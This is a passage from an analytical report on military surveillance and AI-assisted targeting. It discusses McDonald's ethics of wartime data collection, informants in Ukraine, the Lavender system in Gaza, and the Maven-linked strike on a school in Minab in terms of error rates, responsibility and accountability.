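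Many revisionists also hold two more general views, reductivism and individualism. Reductivism is the view that the same moral reasons must justify harm in war and in peacetime. Individualism has a descriptive form, the view that a war consists entirely of the acts of individuals, and an evaluative form, the view that only the well-being of individuals matters morally.

McDonald has two main objections to reductivism. First, revisionists say people lose rights through what they have done, but an army scans civilians before it knows whether they have done anything. The civilians are, in his words, "merely a source of information, a resource to be tapped". His second objection is that war changes who sets the balance between privacy and security. A society can argue about surveillance at home and often challenge it in court, but in war one state imposes a balance on another state's population,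 usually for its own security. Traditionalists can explain this by appealing to the special circumstances of war. For example, they might treat the loss of privacy as collateral damage, or say that insurgents use the people around them as informational human shields.

A revisionist has a good answer to the first objection, which is that harming people who are not liable to harm can still be justified as the lesser evil. Police may close a street to stop a gunman, even though the innocent people living there have not lost any rights. The same principle could justify scanning a city if doing so prevented enough killing. War would change facts such as the number of lives in danger, but not the principle. McDonald allows that the method of balancing may stay the same, but says the relationships between the parties differ. However, states also spy on foreigners in peacetime, generally without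 offering them a hearing, so the one-sidedness he describes seems to come from crossing a border at least as much as from war.

McDonald quotes McMahan's reply to Walzer, which helps with the problem of knowledge. Walzer had complained that McMahan described war as if it were a peacetime activity, in which people could judge each individual's responsibility. McMahan answered that "soldiers must act on the basis of presumptions of liability", which could vary with the context. A soldier need not know each enemy's history if there is good reason to presume that people in that position are responsible for an unjust threat. Revisionists can therefore adjust the evidence they require without changing their view of what makes killing right. McDonald's question remains, however, because the presumption also needs a basis, and in Iraq that basis might have been a database of people whom nobody could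 presume liable to anything.

Revisionism also has an advantage here. Azzam complained that the Americans were occupiers who had violated the rights of a whole country, so violating an individual's rights came naturally to them. If the invasion was unjust, McMahan's theory makes that relevant to the scanning, because the scanning partly protected people who had no right to be there. A traditionalist who judges soldiers separately from their war has more difficulty explaining why Azzam's point should matter. The appeal to necessity explains why armies collect so much data, but it gives them little reason to stop collecting it.

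McDonald's argument against individualism is stronger, at least against its descriptive form. The danger of a hit list arises when an institution joins millions of records, permanently links each to a body and decides to keep them. A soldier scanning people at the gates of Fallujah made none of those decisions, and it would be almost impossible to trace a later killing back to one scan. An account of individual acts could therefore include every scan and still omit what made the collection dangerous.

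The evaluative form is easier to defend. The worst thing the Iraqi files could lead to is a militia killing particular people, and the fear of this is also felt by particular people. An individualist can count both harms, but not the harm to the nation that Khalid meant when he said the collection violated "Iraq's sovereignty" as well as personal freedom. That will not persuade philosophers who think nations have no well-being of their own, and McDonald's article gives them no independent reason to change their minds.

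### The hospital coordinates in Syria

Humanitarian groups also collect sensitive information that armies can use. During the war in Syria, the Syrian government and its ally Russia asked for the coordinates of healthcare facilities, ostensibly to avoid hitting them, and the United Nations supplied the coordinates. Relief groups took part voluntarily but reported strong pressure from donors and UN officials. Both governments had already been accused, on what McDonald calls good grounds, of deliberately attacking healthcare in rebel areas. Many facilities later came under attack, and in 2020 a UN inquiry found it "highly probable" that the Syrian government or its allies had carried out some of the air strikes.

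McDonald gives this as an example of the military use of humanitarian data. The sequence of events is suspicious, but it does not prove that pilots used the UN's list to choose targets. An air force can find a hospital in other ways, and the inquiry's finding, as he reports it, is about who carried out the strikes, not how they chose their targets.

McDonald uses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity to explain what could be wrong with such a transfer. Under this principle, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which people gave it. Some norms govern what is appropriate to reveal, and others govern who may pass information on to whom. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, and the doctor may tell a specialist but not the patient's employer.

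The Syrian case is unusual because the air forces were the intended recipients of the data. Relief groups shared hospital locations on the understanding that the air forces would use them to spare the hospitals, and using them for targeting would break that understanding. The law of war already forbids deliberate attacks on protected hospitals, so condemning the bombing doesn't require a theory of privacy. But contextual integrity identifies a further loss. If relief workers come to believe that the lists are used for targeting, they have good reason to keep the next one secret, and then even an air force that wants to avoid hospitals may not know where they are.

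The idea applies to Iraq more directly. A cleaner gave her fingerprints to get a job on a base, and Khalid gave his to go home. The army then checked their prints against traces from bombings and could share them with immigration officials. McDonald calls military and intelligence organisations "serial context corruptors", but adds that under their own norms, military necessity can justify moving information from one setting to another. That necessity weakens when a war ends, and he suggests that the harm of keeping the data may then outweigh the benefit. This is a better argument for deleting the Iraqi files than any general right to privacy, because it holds even if the army once had a reason to collect them.

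### What a commander should have known

When an institution produces the knowledge behind an attack, it is harder to say who must answer for a mistake. McDonald points out that no individual can check the whole process that produced the picture on a screen, and most people in the chain never learn what harms made their decision possible. Computers add to the difficulty because they can find connections that no analyst would see, but their output is a probability.

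Command responsibility is the law's main way of holding someone other than the person who fired responsible. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*, divide it into three elements: a relationship between superior and subordinate, the superior's knowledge of the subordinate's crime, and the superior's failure to prevent or repress it. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, it is enough that a military commander *should* have known in the circumstances. McDonald devoted a 2019 chapter to the subject, "Autonomous Agents and Command Responsibility", in a Routledge handbook on war, law and technology. In his 2020 article, he mentions the doctrine only briefly, noting that it depends on the information available to commanders.

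This makes the doctrine a poor fit for the errors in the earlier cases. It requires a crime, and someone who kills a civilian after honestly mistaking him for a fighter has usually not committed one. The inspector general found no violation of the law of war in Kabul, so McKenzie was not accepting responsibility for a subordinate's crime.

Probabilities also make the knowledge test awkward to apply. Suppose a system is wrong about one in ten of the people it marks as fighters. A commander who approves a hundred of its targets can expect about ten mistakes but does not know which targets they are. The doctrine concerns knowledge of crimes, and the commander knows only an error rate. A better legal question is whether the commander took all feasible precautions to verify each target, such as asking how old a record was or whether a second source was independent of the first. Ignorance would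 be a weak defence for a commander who made no such checks.

Lawyers disagree more about the remedy than about whether the problem exists. International criminal law has largely rested on the assumption that people commit crimes, with intent, knowledge and control, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) argues that its forms of responsibility must evolve. Commanders can be criminally liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates, even without sharing the guilty state of mind. In *AI Enabled Weapons*, Jenks and Roff (2022) similarly expect that this theory of liability will have to change, because AI-enabled systems will challenge commanders in ways that earlier "smart" systems did not.

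The philosopher Tom Simpson studies decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for people who remain formally responsible for approving them. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, he argues that managing the risks of advanced versions of these systems will shift responsibility for combat performance towards the institutions that design, build, authorise and regulate them. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) opposes such a shift and calls for reasserting the responsibility of human command. It warns that leaders may use confidence scores and procedures as "moral insulation", so that killing feels technically authorised and no longer their own.

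Each position addresses a failure that the other misses. A commander can refuse to approve a target on weak evidence, but cannot discover from the command post that a contractor attached the wrong name to a fingerprint years earlier. The institution could have found that error by auditing its files, or removed it by deleting files it no longer needed. McDonald insists on judging institutions as well as individuals, which suits this kind of error. Command responsibility is hard to apply to it, because the contractor was never the commander's subordinate and a careless database entry is not a war crime.

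## Civilian informants in Ukraine and AI-generated targets in Gaza and Iran

In Iraq, American soldiers collected information from civilians who mostly had little choice. Civilians with smartphones can also volunteer information about soldiers, and an opposing force can use it almost immediately. *Digital Connectivity and Digital Informants in War* (McDonald, 2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how this affects civilians' protection from attack. A digital informant is a civilian who sends militarily useful information to a force by phone or internet, usually without an ongoing relationship with that force. McDonald distinguishes informants from collaborators, who work systematically for a security force. He thinks phones have made occasional informants a greater threat relative to established networks of agents.

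Suppose a villager sees an armoured vehicle outside a farm. If she describes it in a phone call, the listener has to judge whether she can tell a tank from a troop carrier, and work out which farm she means. If she sends a photograph, an analyst can identify the model without relying on her knowledge. The phone's coordinates and the landmarks in the picture give the vehicle's location in a form that can go straight into the targeting chain. McDonald calls such data "trusted, timely, rich, and precise". The picture could still be old or staged, and it may not show who else is in the farmhouse.

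McDonald notes that Ukraine's government built tools for reporting Russian forces into its general platform for digital services. The platform, Diia, also holds people's identity documents. Ukrainians sign in through Diia to use eVorog, a reporting chatbot launched in 2022, so the authorities know who sent each report. This discourages false reports but also creates a record of informants.

### When an informant may be attacked

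McDonald cites a 2023 report in which the International Committee of the Red Cross accepted that civilians' digital activity can amount to direct participation in hostilities and so make them lose their protection. Lawyers disagree about which acts count and how long the loss of protection lasts.

The Red Cross's 2009 guidance defines direct participation in hostilities narrowly. Sending tactical intelligence to an attacking force can qualify when it is part of a specific operation, but general help for the war effort does not, because otherwise much of a country's population would become liable to attack. Civilians regain protection after each act, which is meant to prevent attacks on those who pose no military threat at the time.

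McDonald describes an extreme version of this view, in which informants are liable to be targeted only if their information is used directly for an attack, and only during the second or so it takes to send. He objects that soldiers cannot know how the enemy will use a message, and could not time a shot to the press of a button. In practice, the rule would protect civilians who were directly helping to aim an attack.

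This is a strong objection to the one-second rule but a weaker one to the 2009 guidance, which also counts preparations that are an integral part of the act. A man who climbs a hill to photograph a gun battery for the other side's artillery could arguably be liable to attack before he sends anything. Even when an informant is protected from attack, soldiers can still detain him or take his phone.

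A broader reading would make more informants liable to attack, but McDonald finds it equally troubling because it has no obvious limit. Researchers who work out locations from public photographs can produce something more useful to an attacker than a report of a single tank. One researcher might send the result to an army while another publishes it online, where the same army finds it. Their work is identical, so a principle based on its usefulness would cover both, along with a huge number of other people with internet access.

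The broad reading is also hard to apply in practice, because a soldier who sees a woman holding up a phone does not know whether she is reporting his position or calling her sister. Because of the base-rate problem, a rule of thumb based on phones would mostly pick out the wrong people. The narrow reading exposes soldiers to a danger they often cannot lawfully answer with force, while the broad reading shifts much of that danger to bystanders. McDonald does not choose a threshold between them.

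McDonald turns instead to two areas of policy, the first of which is training. Armies have taught soldiers to treat the civilians around them as bystanders. Without new procedures, he expects soldiers to improvise, so civilians' treatment would depend on which unit they met. He describes shooting at civilians indiscriminately and executing suspected informants as criminal. There are also long-standing practical reasons for restraint. Children often watch military bases during counterinsurgencies, and detaining them may anger the population more than it protects the base.

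The second is the design of government services. If a state builds a reporting function into an app that people need for other purposes, those people may find it hard to stay neutral, or to show that they have. McDonald wants governments to consider this when they design such systems, and perhaps to negotiate agreements about it. A separate app would make it easier for other people to show that they were not informants, but it would put its users at greater risk, because a soldier at a checkpoint could learn much more from a dedicated reporting app on someone's phone than from an app that millions of people use for their documents.

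McDonald also warns that the problem will become more pressing as armed forces code such distinctions into AI systems that identify targets. A soldier can use judgement in a doubtful case, but software needs a rule or a set of examples in advance.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's targeting systems in Gaza have attracted more attention than any others of this kind. McDonald does not appear to have commented publicly on them, and the comparisons below with cases from his work are this report's own.

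Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed several of these tools, including two decision-support systems. The Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected affiliation with armed groups, so that the military can label them as targets. According to Sylvia (2025), an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), the Israeli signals intelligence agency Unit 8200 has also developed a language model trained on intercepted Palestinian conversations, which analysts can query about particular people.

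Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an investigation by Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known militants, which could include being in a WhatsApp group with another known militant or changing phones every few months, and looked for them in the rest of the population. One source said the training examples had included civil defence workers, which would have taught the system to mistake similar people for fighters. The National (2024) reported that technology experts had warned of "extreme bias error" in relying on such data.

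According to the same officers, Lavender had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that about 90% were correct, and then approved wide use of the lists. One officer described spending around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a listed man entered his family home. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilians to be killed in an attack on a junior militant.

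The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and that its procedures required a separate assessment of expected civilian harm. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tried to reconcile the opposing accounts. They differ less about the software than they seem to, because a database that combines sources could also support a ranking. The more important disagreement is over whether analysts examined each target independently. An officer could examine little in 20 seconds, but outsiders have no records showing how often the checks were that short.

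### How Lavender compares with signature strikes

Attacks based on Lavender's lists resembled personality strikes because the lists named people. They could also resemble signature strikes, because the evidence that a listed man was a fighter could be a pattern in his phone use or contacts. McDonald argues that a name is only one way of connecting a person to a hostile group. His argument applies well here, because a correct name could make weak evidence of membership look stronger than it was.

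The scale was also very different. Obama's campaign involved several hundred strikes over eight years, while Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people within weeks. A count of strikes is not directly comparable to a count of people, and the army did not attack everyone on the list. Even so, no staff could have investigated that many people in that time as thoroughly as American officials examined named targets, whose approval typically took more than a month. American signature strikes did not involve that kind of individual review either, but operators usually had to find and watch a group before attacking it. In Gaza, a listed man could reportedly become a target in his own home after a junior officer's brief check.

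### What an error rate of 10% means

The reported 10% error rate is the share of people on the list who were not fighters, not the share of Gaza's civilians whom the system wrongly flagged. On the reported list of 37,000 names, that would be 3,700 people. If the system assessed a million adults who were not fighters, a round number chosen for illustration, it wrongly flagged 0.37% of them, or about one in 270.

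The share also depends on the score at which the army calls someone a militant. Officers told Abraham that this threshold changed. For example, a strict threshold might give 20,000 names, 5% of them wrong, and a looser one 37,000, 10% of them wrong. The looser threshold would then add 17,000 people, of whom 2,700, or about 16%, are not fighters. The average error rate for the whole list therefore understates the risk of error for people near the bottom.

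Neither rate measures how many civilians died. Suppose the army attacks 100 listed men in their homes and is right about 90 of them. If each strike also kills five relatives or neighbours, the strikes kill ten men by mistake and 500 bystanders. A perfect list would save the ten men, but most of the deaths result from the decision to bomb occupied homes and the number of civilian deaths commanders are willing to accept.

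### Bad rules or a convenient excuse

These figures support David Omand, a former director of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, who blames bad human rules for what happened. If the officers' accounts are correct, people chose the threshold, the length of the check, the practice of attacking men at home and the permitted number of civilian deaths. They could have applied the same lax rules with a card file, or stricter ones with better software.

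But a card file would have run out of names much sooner. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said before the war that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day. A permissive rule can do only limited damage when targets are scarce. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concluded that the evidence suggested the tools were meant more for speed than for accuracy. Omand's explanation accounts for why the individual attacks were so dangerous, and the software helps explain how there could be so many.

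Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, is more suspicious of the people who make the rules. He argues that AI in target recognition promotes a sense of permanent threat and exonerates governments that pursue "forever" wars for political reasons. This makes the technology useful to those governments even if it identifies targets badly. McDonald made a related point about remote warfare, saying that states try to appear not to be responsible while remaining responsible.

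Omand and Downey can both be right, since a commander who wants permissive rules may find it easier to defend a list of targets than a guess. But the Israeli denials fit Downey's thesis less well. The army insisted that its analysts, rather than a machine, had made the decisions, which leaves its officers responsible if their checks were inadequate.

### Maven and the school in Minab

Project Maven began by labelling objects in drone video and has grown into the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence for American commands. The United States used it in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

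On the first day of the war, an American strike hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that it killed 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station. A UN mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

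News organisations have learned, mainly from unnamed officials, that the military relied on old records and thought the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Intelligence officers are expected to check older target data against newer imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings to make this check, for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development platform contained alerts.

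Bloomberg reported in September that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI for the strike on an Iranian primary school. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the findings, gives the details. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag information that was out of date or inconsistent. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

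CNN's sources said people ignored warnings, while Bloomberg's said staff relied on software to warn them. Both accounts could be true, because software can flag an old record from its date alone, but it can detect that a naval base has become a school only if it has the newer evidence and compares the two. The analyst's 2019 note was apparently stored somewhere Maven could not use it. At Hawija, the coalition lacked a crucial fact about the factory, whereas in this case someone in the American system had already recorded the crucial fact.

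EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Both statements may be correct, but they don't establish how much the software contributed. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, suggests a single cause, but the article also lists old intelligence and cuts to the office that protects civilians. The headline is an example of the alibi that Downey describes, although its writer was trying to hold the government to account.

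The Associated Press (2026) found that more than 120 days after the strike, the government had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. Central Command has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Software could be good at comparing thousands of old records with recent images, but if CNN's sources are right, Central Command also needs someone with the authority to put a target on hold when a warning appears.

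### Has military AI been a washout?

*What if Military AI is a Washout?*, an essay from June 2021, proposed that AI would affect war mainly by changing its trade-offs, without giving anyone overwhelming dominance. It offered "hunches" instead of predictions. One was that automating parts of the targeting chain would make earlier mistakes more serious, because people would have less time to notice them. Armed forces would then reorganise to reduce that risk, just as a highly automated factory might need fewer toolmakers and more people to check its computer models.

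The first half of that hunch describes Minab well, but the second half was too optimistic, at least before the strike, since the Pentagon had reportedly cut civilian-protection staff while its commands came to rely more on Maven. The essay also predicted that machines would become very good at recognising large military equipment, but that telling fighters from civilians would remain hard or even impossible. The reports about Lavender give little reason to revise the prediction about civilians.

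Evidence that AI has made targeting more accurate is also scarce. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the system was introduced, with no sign that it had reduced harm. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for them could also have changed. But the finding counts against the claim by officials and companies that greater accuracy is an established benefit.

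Observers disagree about how far AI has changed war. Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* describes American systems as mostly narrow applications that help people process data, and as far from transformative. O'Brien, in *AI is starting to Rule the Battlefield*, sees an enormous acceleration in the use of AI to control weapons, with humans increasingly out of the loop. Their subjects partly differ, since the first covers how a large military organisation adopts software and the second covers the weapons themselves. In Gaza and Iran, software that left the final decision to people had already changed how many targets a staff could process and cut the time it spent on each.
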